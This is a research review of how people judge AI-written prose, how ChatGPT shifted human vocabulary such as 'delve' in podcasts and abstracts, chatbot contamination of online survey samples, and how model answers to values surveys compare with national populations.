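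Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analyzed the same experiment with 131 general readers and counted majority votes. By this count, trained readers favored the human passage in 82.7% of pairs before fine-tuning and the AI passage in 62% afterward. Majority votes tend to exaggerate a preference. If three readers independently chose the human passage 73% of the time, the majority would choose it about 82% of the time. They found no significant gap between the two groups after fine-tuning, but in the larger sample, general readers still favored AI more strongly than trained readers did. The larger sample is more convincing here because 90 majority verdicts per group can easily miss a gap of that size.

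The human passages were imitations that young American writers produced for $75 each, and neither group compared the AI's writing quality with the celebrated authors' originals. The experiment therefore shows only how AI compares with these writers at imitation. Its models are also about two years old, so trained readers might judge an unmodified current model quite differently.

### Other evidence on general readers

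Before these experiments, Porter and Machery (2024) tested poetry in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. According to Smithsonian magazine, 1,634 participants each read five poems by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. They did slightly worse than chance at identifying which poems were AI-generated.

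Nature Asia describes a second experiment in which 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities. Participants who believed a poem was AI-generated rated it lower on 13 of the qualities, whether or not AI had written it. Participants who knew nothing about the source rated the AI poems higher than the human ones. Porter and Machery suggest that people found the AI poems more direct and easier to understand, and mistook this for a sign of a human author.

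Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, disagreed with the favorable view of the poems. His verdict is compatible with the ratings, because a banal poem can please people who don't read much poetry. The choice of poets also favored the AI poems. Chaucer wrote in Middle English, so a modern reader who prefers an easy imitation may simply prefer a poem they can understand.

More recent results are consistent with this. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. The sample is too large for chance to explain the result, but the readers chose to take the quiz, and 54% is close to an even split.

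In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. This suggests that many people like prose that differs from what they write themselves, though it doesn't show a preference for raw model output, since participants had edited the AI text.

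### Why the groups might differ

Repetition is one likely reason professional writers and ordinary readers judge AI prose differently. A reader who sees "tapestry" once may find it vivid, but an editor who has seen it in a quarter of her drafts will not. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models use a smaller vocabulary and less varied phrases than people do, a fault that is hard to notice in a single passage.

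Results from the AI detector Pangram partly support this explanation. Before fine-tuning, trained readers liked passages less the more machine-like Pangram rated them, while general readers were much less sensitive to the difference. Pangram identified 97% of the instructions-only passages as AI but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and trained readers' dislike of machine-like passages largely disappeared with fine-tuning. However, cliché density accounted for only about 16% of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices, so most of what put them off was something else.

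The professional writers may have been reacting to AI text in particular. All 28 had taught undergraduate writing, and one whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed often edited high-school essays and considered themselves good at spotting AI. Another said that "you want to always be picking the person". If these readers recognized ChatGPT's style and marked it down, their judgments would reflect their recent experience with chatbots more than their training in prose. Testing people who use chatbots heavily but have no training in writing would help separate the two explanations.

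Reading time may not explain why professional writers and ordinary readers judge AI prose differently. *Reading Russian poetry*, an eye-tracking study, found no difference in total reading time between poets and novices, although novices sped up as they moved through a poem while poets kept a steady pace. Training may change where people pay attention more than how long they read.

In the prose experiment, the two groups also had different incentives. Trained readers earned $7.50 for each comparison of writing quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded general readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair, but a pair can run to 900 words, which takes three or four minutes to read properly. Some skimmers probably passed this check, and skimming favors prose that is easy to follow and would also lower agreement.

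The groups also seem to have wanted different things from the passages. General readers often praised writing that flowed or was easy to follow, and one complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Trained readers wrote more about the narrator's perspective, imagery and rhythm, but one writer admitted in an interview to looking mainly for readability.

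### Explaining what the scene already implies

Models often state a feeling or a relationship that the reader could have inferred. In one pair of passages imitating Annie Ernaux, a working-class narrator and her father eat in an expensive restaurant. In one version, the narrator says that "both of us felt uncomfortable with the opulence of the space". In the other, she watches a richer girl eat and remarks, "In those days, I didn't know what yogurt was."

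Two trained readers independently preferred the yogurt to the explanation. One wrote that the explanation nearly condescended to the reader, and the other liked having to work out the scene from what the narrator didn't know. By their standard, the explanation is a defect. The writers who edited the 1,057 model paragraphs made about 1,450 cuts or changes of this kind, an average of more than one per paragraph.

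The published comments don't include a general reader's view of the Ernaux pair. On another pair, a general reader chose the passage in simple language because the other one required rereading, while a trained reader chose the harder passage for its distinctive voice. The sentence about opulence makes the point of the scene clear, which helps a reader who wants to understand it the first time.

Training a model to stop explaining would improve its prose by professional writers' standards but might worsen it by ordinary readers' standards. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't show the professionally edited paragraphs to general readers, so it is unclear how much those readers would miss the explanations. The professionals' objection also has limits, since they cut exposition about as often from paragraphs they rated highly as from ones they rated poorly, whereas clichés and awkward wording were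 less common in the highly rated paragraphs. The type of writing matters too, because a chatbot's user has often asked for an explanation.

### Trained judgment and the actual audience

The argument for trained readers is that they can tell good prose from bad. They agree with one another far more than general readers do, and they can point to the sentence that caused their reaction. An untrained reader may feel that a passage is flat without knowing why, which gives a developer little to act on.

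The 28 writers may have agreed because similar training taught them the same taste. They were mostly between 25 and 35, all lived in the United States, and nearly all came from MFA programs. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl's history of those programs, in which "show, don't tell" was the slogan of the 1940s and 1950s before "find your voice" replaced it. Trained readers from another decade or country might have judged the sentence about opulence less harshly. One interviewed writer compared AI's homogenizing voice to the homogenizing effect of American MFA programs.

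This reply is fair, but it doesn't discredit the trained readers' judgment. They chose AI passages 27% of the time before fine-tuning and 58% after, without knowing which passages were AI, so they weren't simply loyal to colleagues or hostile to machines. General readers moved in the same direction, from 57% to 70%. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned models covered only 30 of the 50 authors, but both groups apparently saw an improvement. A developer who followed the trained readers would have made a change that general readers also liked.

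General readers have a different claim to be the reference, since most prose is written for them. If they enjoy a passage, it seems odd to call it defective because a writing student doesn't. Chakrabarty and colleagues regard their college-educated readers as broadly representative of people who buy books, and publishers will care what such people choose.

A quick choice between two short passages is a poor guide to what readers would value in a whole novel, or in the hundredth answer from the same chatbot. The readers also barely agreed with one another (kappa of 0.08), so there was little common taste for a developer to follow. They were college-educated Americans and Britons judging literary imitations, whereas the audience for most chatbot prose includes many people who read English as a second language and want an email or an explanation. Ease of reading may matter even more to that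 audience.

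## How ChatGPT changed the speech it is measured against

Anyone who claims that ChatGPT overuses "delve" assumes that people's use of the word doesn't depend on the model. If people pick up words from a chatbot, the gap between their usage and the chatbot's shrinks even if the model hasn't changed. A researcher who tracks only the gap will then conclude that the model has improved.

Written text can't easily show whether people have picked up words from ChatGPT, because an email containing "delve" may have been written by ChatGPT. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied speech, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. Their greatly expanded 2026 version covers podcasts up to April of that year.

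### Estimating what people would have said

A word can become more popular for many reasons, so comparing its use before and after ChatGPT's release isn't enough. Yakura and colleagues used the synthetic control method, which economists apply to questions such as how a new law affected one state. They blend data from states without the law into an artificial state that behaved like the real one beforehand, then see how far the two diverge. In the podcast study, "delve" takes the place of the state, and the blend consists of other words, called donors:

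$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_j w_j\, y_{j,t}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here $y_{j,t}$ is the use of donor word $j$ in month $t$. The researchers chose the weights $w_j$ so that the blend followed "delve" as closely as possible during the six years before the release. After the release, $\hat{y}_t$ estimates how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT.

Suppose that "delve" used to appear in 10 of every 1,000 episodes, and two donor words appeared in 5 and 15 (invented numbers). The average of the two donors matches "delve". If the donors later rise to 6 and 16, their new average is 11, which is the expected figure for "delve". An actual figure of 16 would then be about 45% higher than expected.

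The method fails if ChatGPT also changed how often people say the donor words used for comparison. Yakura and colleagues excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since someone who says "delve" more often may say "explore" less. They also kept only words whose frequency stays about the same when GPT models edit human text. They acknowledge that these steps can't rule out some influence on the donor words.

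### "Delve" in podcasts

Yakura and colleagues began with 1,407,131 English-language episodes published since 2017. To find real conversations, they required at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute slice. They then trained a classifier on human ratings of how spontaneous the speech sounded, using signs such as hesitations and self-corrections, and removed episodes that seemed scripted. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of audio.

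The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" differed from its expected level.

| Podcasts | December 2023 to May 2024 | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Mixed sample of topics | +9% | −35% |

For science and technology, the 95% interval around the 44% rise runs from 22% to 63%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis for 100 donor words, as if ChatGPT had favored each one. None departed from its expected path as sharply as "delve". The evidence from other categories is weaker, and in sports podcasts "delve" was 7% below its expected level.

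Some of the rise may not have come from spontaneous speech. Both screens covered only the middle of an episode, but a single "delve" anywhere in it counted. A host who read out an introduction written by ChatGPT and then chatted freely for an hour could have added to the total. Other speakers may have been discussing the word itself after Paul Graham's post in April 2024.

That dispute is unlikely to explain the results for other words. Of the 36 words that GPT models favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts than expected, 13 of them clearly so. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed elevated after "delve" had fallen. Two words, including "underscore", clearly declined. When the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out on one of 28 earlier dates, they found no average change.

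*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a similar but less clear pattern in 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. As a group, twenty words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms barely changed in frequency. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, but only from about 30 uses to about 50, which could be chance. "Realm" and "crucial" became significantly less common. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether the overall rise was ordinary language change.

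The later fall in "delve" has at least two possible causes. It began around mid-2024, when OpenAI gave free users GPT-4o, which used the word less. By then, many people had also learned to associate the word with AI. Less exposure should only have returned "delve" to its expected level, so a drop below that level suggests that speakers were avoiding it. The evidence for such a drop is fairly weak. In the mixed sample, the interval runs from −57% to −7%, and the expected level is less certain three years after ChatGPT's release than one year after.

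### Synonyms borrowed from a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot changes how a particular person speaks, which the podcasts can't show. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair". The word each participant saw was chosen at random. After each of 12 rounds, participants described the correct picture aloud.

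Participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%. They then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures with no chatbot present. They still used the chatbot's words 58% of the time and the alternatives 23%. When asked which word they preferred, they chose the chatbot's in 63% of cases. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

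This is good evidence that a chatbot can influence which familiar word someone says a few minutes later. Yakura and colleagues call this "entrenchment", which seems premature after a single session. Participants were describing the new pictures for an imagined future player, so they had some reason to reuse words that had just worked in the game. People borrow one another's words in conversation to a similar degree, and the experiment doesn't show that chatbots are especially influential. Chatbots may still matter more for the language as a whole, because millions of people talk to the same popular model.

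### A label that no longer fits

OpenAI's models changed how often they used "delve" while people's use of the word was also changing. Yakura and colleagues asked several GPT models to polish scientific abstracts written between 2019 and 2022. The odds that a polished abstract contained "delve" were about 380 times the odds for the human original with GPT-3.5, 100 times with GPT-4 Turbo and 40 times with GPT-4o. With GPT-5 they were about 0.7 times the original odds, so GPT-5 used the word less than the human authors had.

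*Beyond Via* (2026) also reports that newer models have abandoned "delve" and "intricate". In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million full scientific papers and found that "delve" declined sharply there too in 2025, after peaking in 2024.

A reader who takes "delve" as a sign of AI is relying on a comparison between GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and people who wrote before ChatGPT. For GPT-5, the skew is reversed, and the model uses the word less often than people do. Readers may keep associating "delve" with AI after models have stopped overusing it, which is unfortunate for the Nigerian writers who already avoid the word so that reviewers won't suspect them.

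### Judges who use AI

Chatbots can also affect the people who judge them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes participants who use a chatbot for help, participants who let software complete a whole study, and participants who use no AI but have changed their behavior because of it. Someone who has picked up a chatbot's vocabulary belongs in the last group, and screening for AI use would not find them.

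In one pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. At best, this figure is an upper limit on AI use, because people also copy and paste for other reasons.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a stricter test in mid-2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted something for every open-ended question. In the same five-minute survey, the test flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They could not confirm that any particular answer came from AI, but the flagged answers were longer and more alike. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, compared with 1 of the 153 others.

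Agents, programs that take surveys by themselves, seem much rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents at rates of 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else. The results of *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) are more worrying. Between 6% and 41% of online participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, and people online may fail more often than people in a room with a researcher because they pay less attention. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* that agents now cost so little to run that current estimates are a poor guide to the future.

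Even 8% of raters using a chatbot could matter when the measured preference is small. Suppose raters have no real preference between human and AI prose, but 8% let a chatbot choose for them. If the chatbot always picked the AI passage, the group would appear to choose AI 54% of the time, more than the 52.4% in Juzek and Ward's second experiment.

In multiple-choice tasks, careless clicking may be a more common problem than AI use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, flagged participants did worse on a reading question that current chatbots answered correctly, so they had probably used AI only for the written answers. Random clicking pulls a result toward 50% and makes real preferences look weaker.

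Researchers know about the problem but don't have a reliable solution. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44% of respondents who collect data from crowdworkers said they had seen signs of AI use in it. About half of this group were unsure what precautions to take.

Removing suspicious answers can distort the human sample too. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) sorted written answers from an American survey into categories, including "probable AI". GPT-4o did most of the sorting, with instructions that AI answers tend to have formal language and very good grammar, so real people who write that way could end up in the AI category. If researchers then dropped those answers, the remaining sample would be less formal than the population, and chatbots would look more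 formal by comparison.

### Going back to a time before ChatGPT

One way to avoid all this is to use people from the past as the reference. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues did this in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths during the pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

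For each word, they projected the share of 2024 abstracts that would have contained it without ChatGPT. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), their preprint, gives the formula:

$$q_{2024} = p_{2022} + 2\max(p_{2022} - p_{2021},\ 0)$$

Here $p$ is the actual share in a given year. The formula extends any growth between 2021 and 2022 for two more years. It never projects a decline, which helps avoid exaggerating a word's excess. The formula leaves out 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected that year's data.

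Kobak and colleagues found "delves" in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. Juzek and Ward found that its uses per million words rose 68-fold between 2020 and 2024. The studies used different units, but the choice of baseline year probably explains some of the difference.

Kobak and colleagues also measured the share of abstracts containing at least one of a set of marker words. That share exceeded the projection by 13.4 percentage points for a set of ten common words and by 13.6 for a separate set of 291 rarer ones. They conclude that scientists used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

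This conclusion requires that people's own habits stayed close to the projection. Kobak and colleagues admit that they can't distinguish text written by a language model from text by someone who has adopted its words, but they expect adoption to be much smaller and slower. The podcast results support this for "delves", since its 44% rise in podcasts is far smaller than its 28-fold rise in abstracts. The assumption is less secure for common words such as "crucial" and "particularly", where a modest change in how scientists write could account for part of the excess, so the 13.5% is not quite a strict minimum.

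### Frozen and current baselines

A baseline from before ChatGPT misses later changes in the language, while one from the present includes them along with whatever people have picked up from models. In an invented example, people used a word 10 times per million in 2021 and 11 times in 2022. Kobak and colleagues' formula, applied to these rates, projects 13 for 2024. Suppose ordinary change alone would have brought the rate to 14 that year, but ChatGPT's influence raised it to 20, about the same proportional increase as for "delve" in science podcasts. Suppose also that an old model uses the word 40 times per million and a newer one 13 times.

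| Baseline | Human rate per million | Ratio for the old model | Ratio for the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 2022 | 11 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Projection for 2024 | 13 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| People in 2024 if ChatGPT had never existed | 14 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| People in 2024 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.65 |

The old model uses the word 3.6 times as often as people did in 2022, but only 2.0 times as often as people do now, two years later. The model is the same, but people use the word nine more times per million. Three of those extra uses come from ordinary change, so part of the fall in measured overuse is legitimate. The other six come from people copying the model. The newer model uses the word slightly more often than people did in 2022 and a third less often than they do now.

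A baseline frozen at one date becomes less accurate as people's writing changes. Bekkerman and colleagues found that most trends in scientific writing continued after 2022. In computer science, the share of papers with a "Related Work" section rose from 32% in 2015 to 66% in 2025, and much of that rise came before ChatGPT. A model that included the section in two thirds of its papers would match authors in 2025 but look badly skewed against those in 2015. Projecting the trend forward helps for a few years, but it can't account for unforeseen events such as a pandemic.

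A current baseline can also be too low if people avoid words they associate with AI. In the mixed podcast sample, "delve" ended up 35% below its expected level. A model that used the word at the expected rate would therefore appear to overuse it by about 54%.

The most useful baseline for isolating a model's own habits would be people today if chatbots had never existed, but nobody can observe them. Synthetic controls estimate how they would talk, but such estimates will probably get harder to make. Yakura and colleagues limited their main analysis to the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release, when most users were talking to GPT-3.5. People now use many models that overuse different words, so fewer words can safely serve as donors.

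## Model values compared with the populations of whole countries

Researchers can study a model's values by giving it a questionnaire that people have already answered, usually as part of national samples. Most such studies have found that models answer like residents of rich Western countries, so their answers are skewed relative to most of the world's population.

### Psychology's narrow samples

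The complaint behind these studies dates back to at least 2010, when Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan objected in *The Weirdest People in the World?* that behavioral scientists drew conclusions about human beings in general from samples of WEIRD people. When researchers repeated experiments in other societies, the results often changed, even for basic matters such as visual illusions and spatial reasoning. WEIRD people also tended to fall at one end of the range. For example, they are unusually individualistic and trusting of strangers. A larger American sample would not have solved the problem, because it would only have measured the same unusual group more precisely.

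*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) cites a count in which 84% of the papers from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, focused on Western populations.

### GPT and the World Values Survey

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, applied the critique to language models. (Henrich was one of them.) OpenAI had described GPT-4 as showing "human-level performance" on some tests, and they asked which humans that meant. To find out, they used the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. Its seventh wave gave them 94,278 respondents from 65 nations. The analysis had three steps:

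1. They collected 1,000 answers from a GPT model to each question.
2. For each country, they correlated GPT's answers with people's average answers across the survey's questions. This gave each country a score for how closely GPT resembled its people.
3. They correlated those scores with each country's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 countries.

GPT resembled people less the greater their country's cultural distance from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70. Squaring that figure gives 0.49, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance. When Atari and colleagues grouped the countries by their answers, GPT fell closest to the United States and Uruguay and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

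The distances came from Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020), who adapted a statistic that geneticists use to compare populations. The statistic is the share of the variation in people's answers that lies between two countries rather than within them. If Americans and Canadians gave every answer in the same proportions, the distance between them would be 0. The answers came from earlier waves of the World Values Survey, so both variables in the correlation depend on the same survey. If GPT had answered as Americans do, that alone would have almost guaranteed a strong negative correlation.

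GPT's resemblance to a country's people had a correlation of 0.85 with both the country's score on the UN's Human Development Index and its income per head. These correlations are stronger than the one with distance from the United States, so GPT's answers may have been more typical of rich countries in general than of America in particular.

GPT also resembled WEIRD people on a test of thinking style. The test asks which two of three things belong together, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". WEIRD people tend to choose hair and beard, which are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo, since shampoo is used on hair. Across 20 such questions, GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

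Newer models show much the same pattern. In 2026 The Economist gave World Values Survey questions to 25 frontier models, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article at length. The magazine placed the models on the survey's two standard axes, running from traditional to secular values and from "survival" (economic security and safety) to "self-expression" (personal freedom). Most models fell in the same quarter of the map as the Western democracies but were generally more secular and more self-expressive than the countries there. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception, because it scored high on self-expression but gave answers much friendlier to religion.

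The Economist also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie answered that God is extremely important and that it was very proud to be a British citizen, which suggests that training text strongly influences such answers. The language of the question also affects the answers. The Economist describes a study in which Hannah Waight and colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favored its government compared with the answers in English.

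### Chinese models and American answers

If the skew came mainly from American companies' choices, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models. They used 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, and a 36-item questionnaire about moral priorities. They compared the models' answers with survey answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people, and with questionnaire answers from about 500 people in each country.

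They rescaled each set of ratings to have an average of zero and a standard spread, then measured each model's similarity to individual people on a scale from −1 to 1. On both tests, the models answered more like the Americans than the Chinese participants. Five models refused some of the survey questions, such as the one on abortion, so the main survey comparison covers the other 15. Their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking the questions in the language of the participants' country raised similarity by about 0.04, as did telling the model that it was a national of that country.

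A few questions produced much of the gap. Models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, the difference came from items about caring for others, which models and Americans rated highly. Haslett and colleagues suggest that English training text, training on the output of American models and post-training for harmlessness could all contribute, but companies disclose too little for anyone to be sure.

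The conclusion that Chinese models tend to reinforce American values is more specific than a comparison of two countries can support. A model that answered like a typical Swede would also have been closer to the Americans than to the Chinese.

An earlier study by Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded instead that Chinese models were collectivist and American ones individualist. According to Haslett and colleagues, the study's only human sample was 30 Chinese university students, who stood in for Westerners on the assumption that young, educated people are more individualistic.

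The average of even a proper national sample can be a poor guide to its members. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese participants' ratings. By this measure, a model that reproduced the Chinese average perfectly would have looked slightly more American than Chinese.

### Europeans by country, income and religion

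Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked whether nationality is the right way to divide people. They used the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which covers 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They avoided the World Values Survey partly because current models have probably seen its questions and published results during training.

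They selected 47 questions on topics such as trust, climate change, gay rights and personal values, and put each one to ten models 20 times, in English. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. (One Mistral model counts twice because the researchers ran it at two levels of reasoning.) They took each model's most common answer and dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. If a person answers $x$ and the model answers $y$ on a question with $R$ possible answers, the score for that question is

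$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{|x - y|}{R}$$

If a person answers 8 and the model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, the score is $1 - 3/11 = 0.73$. The person's overall alignment is the average score over all questions.

The formula favors models that stay near the middle. A model that always answered 5 on this scale could never score below 0.55, while one that answered 0 or 10 could score as low as 0.09. Overall alignment ranged from 0.58 to 0.745. Claude Opus 4.7, one of two models that tended to choose the midpoint, scored highest. Its lead may therefore come more from cautious answers than from shared values. Wightman and colleagues found that some groups' habit of choosing extreme answers didn't explain the main differences between groups.

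Those differences look small on a scale from 0 to 1, but they follow a clear pattern:

| Groups compared | Difference in average alignment |
|---|---|
| Sweden over Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants over Muslims | 0.051 |
| Most over least comfortable with household income | 0.039 |
| Women over men | 0.010 |

Alignment also rose with education, with a noticeable jump from master's degrees to doctorates. Models were therefore closest to prosperous, educated and less religious people even within Europe. However, people living on farms or in the countryside had higher alignment than people in big cities, which doesn't fit the stereotype that models reflect the views of city professionals.

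Wightman and colleagues compared the influence of nationality and social position by trying to predict each person's alignment with a model from their country and from 15 personal characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was about as much as the personal characteristics explained together, or more. The best predictions using both kinds of information explained 28% to 43%. More than half of the variation remained unexplained for every model, so a model can agree much more with one person than with another of the same nationality, income and religion.

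To test whether Bulgarians scored lower simply because fewer of them are rich or highly educated, the researchers reweighted each country's respondents so that all countries had roughly the same social makeup. The differences between countries barely shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

How much country matters depends on the questions. On the 21 questions that describe a person with some trait or value and ask how similar the respondent is, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and one Mistral model. Questions about policy and institutions may reflect a country's politics and media more than its people's basic values. A study of "values" that includes both kinds of question can therefore make country look more important than a study limited to the abstract questions about traits and values.

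### Counting countries or counting people

The European Social Survey provides weights that give each country influence in proportion to its population. Wightman and colleagues didn't use them, so that large countries wouldn't drive the results. They did correct each national sample for the kinds of people who are less likely to respond.

This decision also determines the reference population. Suppose a survey interviews 1,600 people in each of two countries, one with 80 million people and one with 2 million, and a model's average alignment is 0.70 in the large country and 0.60 in the small one (invented numbers).

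| Weighting | Overall alignment | Large country's deviation | Small country's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal samples | 0.65 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| By population | 0.698 | +0.002 | −0.098 |

The model's distance from each country's residents is the same in both rows, and the countries remain 0.10 apart. With equal samples, the small country looks moderately below average and the large one moderately above. When countries are weighted by population, the large country almost entirely determines the average, so the small one looks like an outlier.

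A study of differences between countries can reasonably leave out the population weights, since a few large countries would otherwise largely determine the baseline. But the result describes a collection of national samples, and measuring how well a model represents the average European would require the weights. Leaving them out could also affect the figures for religious or income groups, whose members are spread unevenly across countries. Atari and colleagues similarly gave each of their 49 countries one point in the correlation, regardless of its size.

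### Answers that no country gives

All of these comparisons find the population that a model resembles most, even if the resemblance is weak. *Machine Bias*, by Boelaert and colleagues, argues that models don't answer polls like any social group. On each topic, the models they tested gave answers that varied little and were strongly biased, but the direction of the bias changed randomly from one topic to the next. A model might answer like one small group on taxes and like a different one on religion.

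*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) tested 43 models on questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found that they favored certain positions and labels, such as whichever answer had the letter "A". When the researchers shuffled the answers to remove this effect, the responses became nearly random, so the models appeared to represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

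Random answering does not describe more recent models well. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 55 World Values Survey questions that countries answer very differently, asking each one five times. Claude gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions with more than one usable answer. Its answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, while the United States came fourteenth (0.77).

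On 31 of the 47 questions, however, Claude's answer was outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. Pourdavood calls this "beyond-human extremity". Some examples:

| Question | Claude | Lowest and highest country averages |
|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
| Is the death penalty justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 |
| Do men make better political leaders? (4 = strongly disagree) | 4 | 1.73 to 3.69 |
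| Income equality (scale of 1 to 10) | 2 | 4.37 to 9.37 |

The name "beyond-human" is misleading because Pourdavood compared one respondent with country averages. A country can average 10 only if everyone answers 10. In the most tolerant country, the average for homosexuality was 9.02, so some people there must have answered 10. Claude's answer is therefore outside the range of country averages but ordinary for an individual. A fairer test would count how many of the survey's respondents gave a set of answers similar to Claude's. Members of some progressive political parties might well come close to it.

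The combined scores are also less extreme than the individual answers. On the self-expression axis, measured in standard deviations between countries, Claude scored 1.881 and Denmark 1.869. Claude scored higher than every country, as Pourdavood reports, but its lead over Denmark was negligible.

The lack of variation is the more convincing evidence that models don't resemble populations. If a model always gives the same answer, and a share $s$ of the population gives that answer, the total variation distance between them is $1 - s$. On a question where the most popular answer gets 40%, a model that never varies can't get closer than 0.6. By this measure, such a model differs from every divided population, including one whose majority it always agrees with. Whether developers should make a model's answers vary as a population's do is a question for pluralistic alignment. One argument against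 it is that a person who gave a different opinion each time someone asked would seem unreliable.

Boelaert and colleagues found that bias changes direction at random, while Pourdavood found consistently liberal answers on moral and social questions. The studies used different models and questions, so both could be right about the models they tested. Pourdavood attributes the consistency largely to Claude's constitution, because a model that always applies a principle such as choosing the least discriminatory response will give answers at the end of the scale. But The Economist found that most frontier models, including models from companies that don't use this constitution, went further than Western countries. Claude Opus 4.7 also preferred midpoints in Wightman and colleagues' study, which suggests that extreme answers are not a fixed trait of Claude models, although that study used different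 questions.

### What a survey answer shows

Comparing countries requires questions that mean roughly the same thing everywhere. Suppose that in one country, people who value obedience also tend to be religious, while in another they tend to trust the police. The same score on a scale that combines such questions could then reflect different attitudes in each country. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods, who warned in a 2016 study that the World Values Survey's value scales aren't comparable enough outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The measurements are therefore least reliable for many of the countries whose values seem furthest from those of models.

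Some questions also ask about experience. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which used the survey to build a test for models, found that certain items captured people's circumstances more than their values. One question asks how often the police or military interfere in people's private lives in the respondent's neighborhood. GPT-3.5 has no neighborhood to describe, but in Zhou and colleagues' study it answered "not at all", as did 77% of Singaporeans and only 23% of Kenyans. This counted toward GPT-3.5's resemblance to WEIRD countries, but Singaporeans and Kenyans may have answered differently only because the police behave differently in the two countries.

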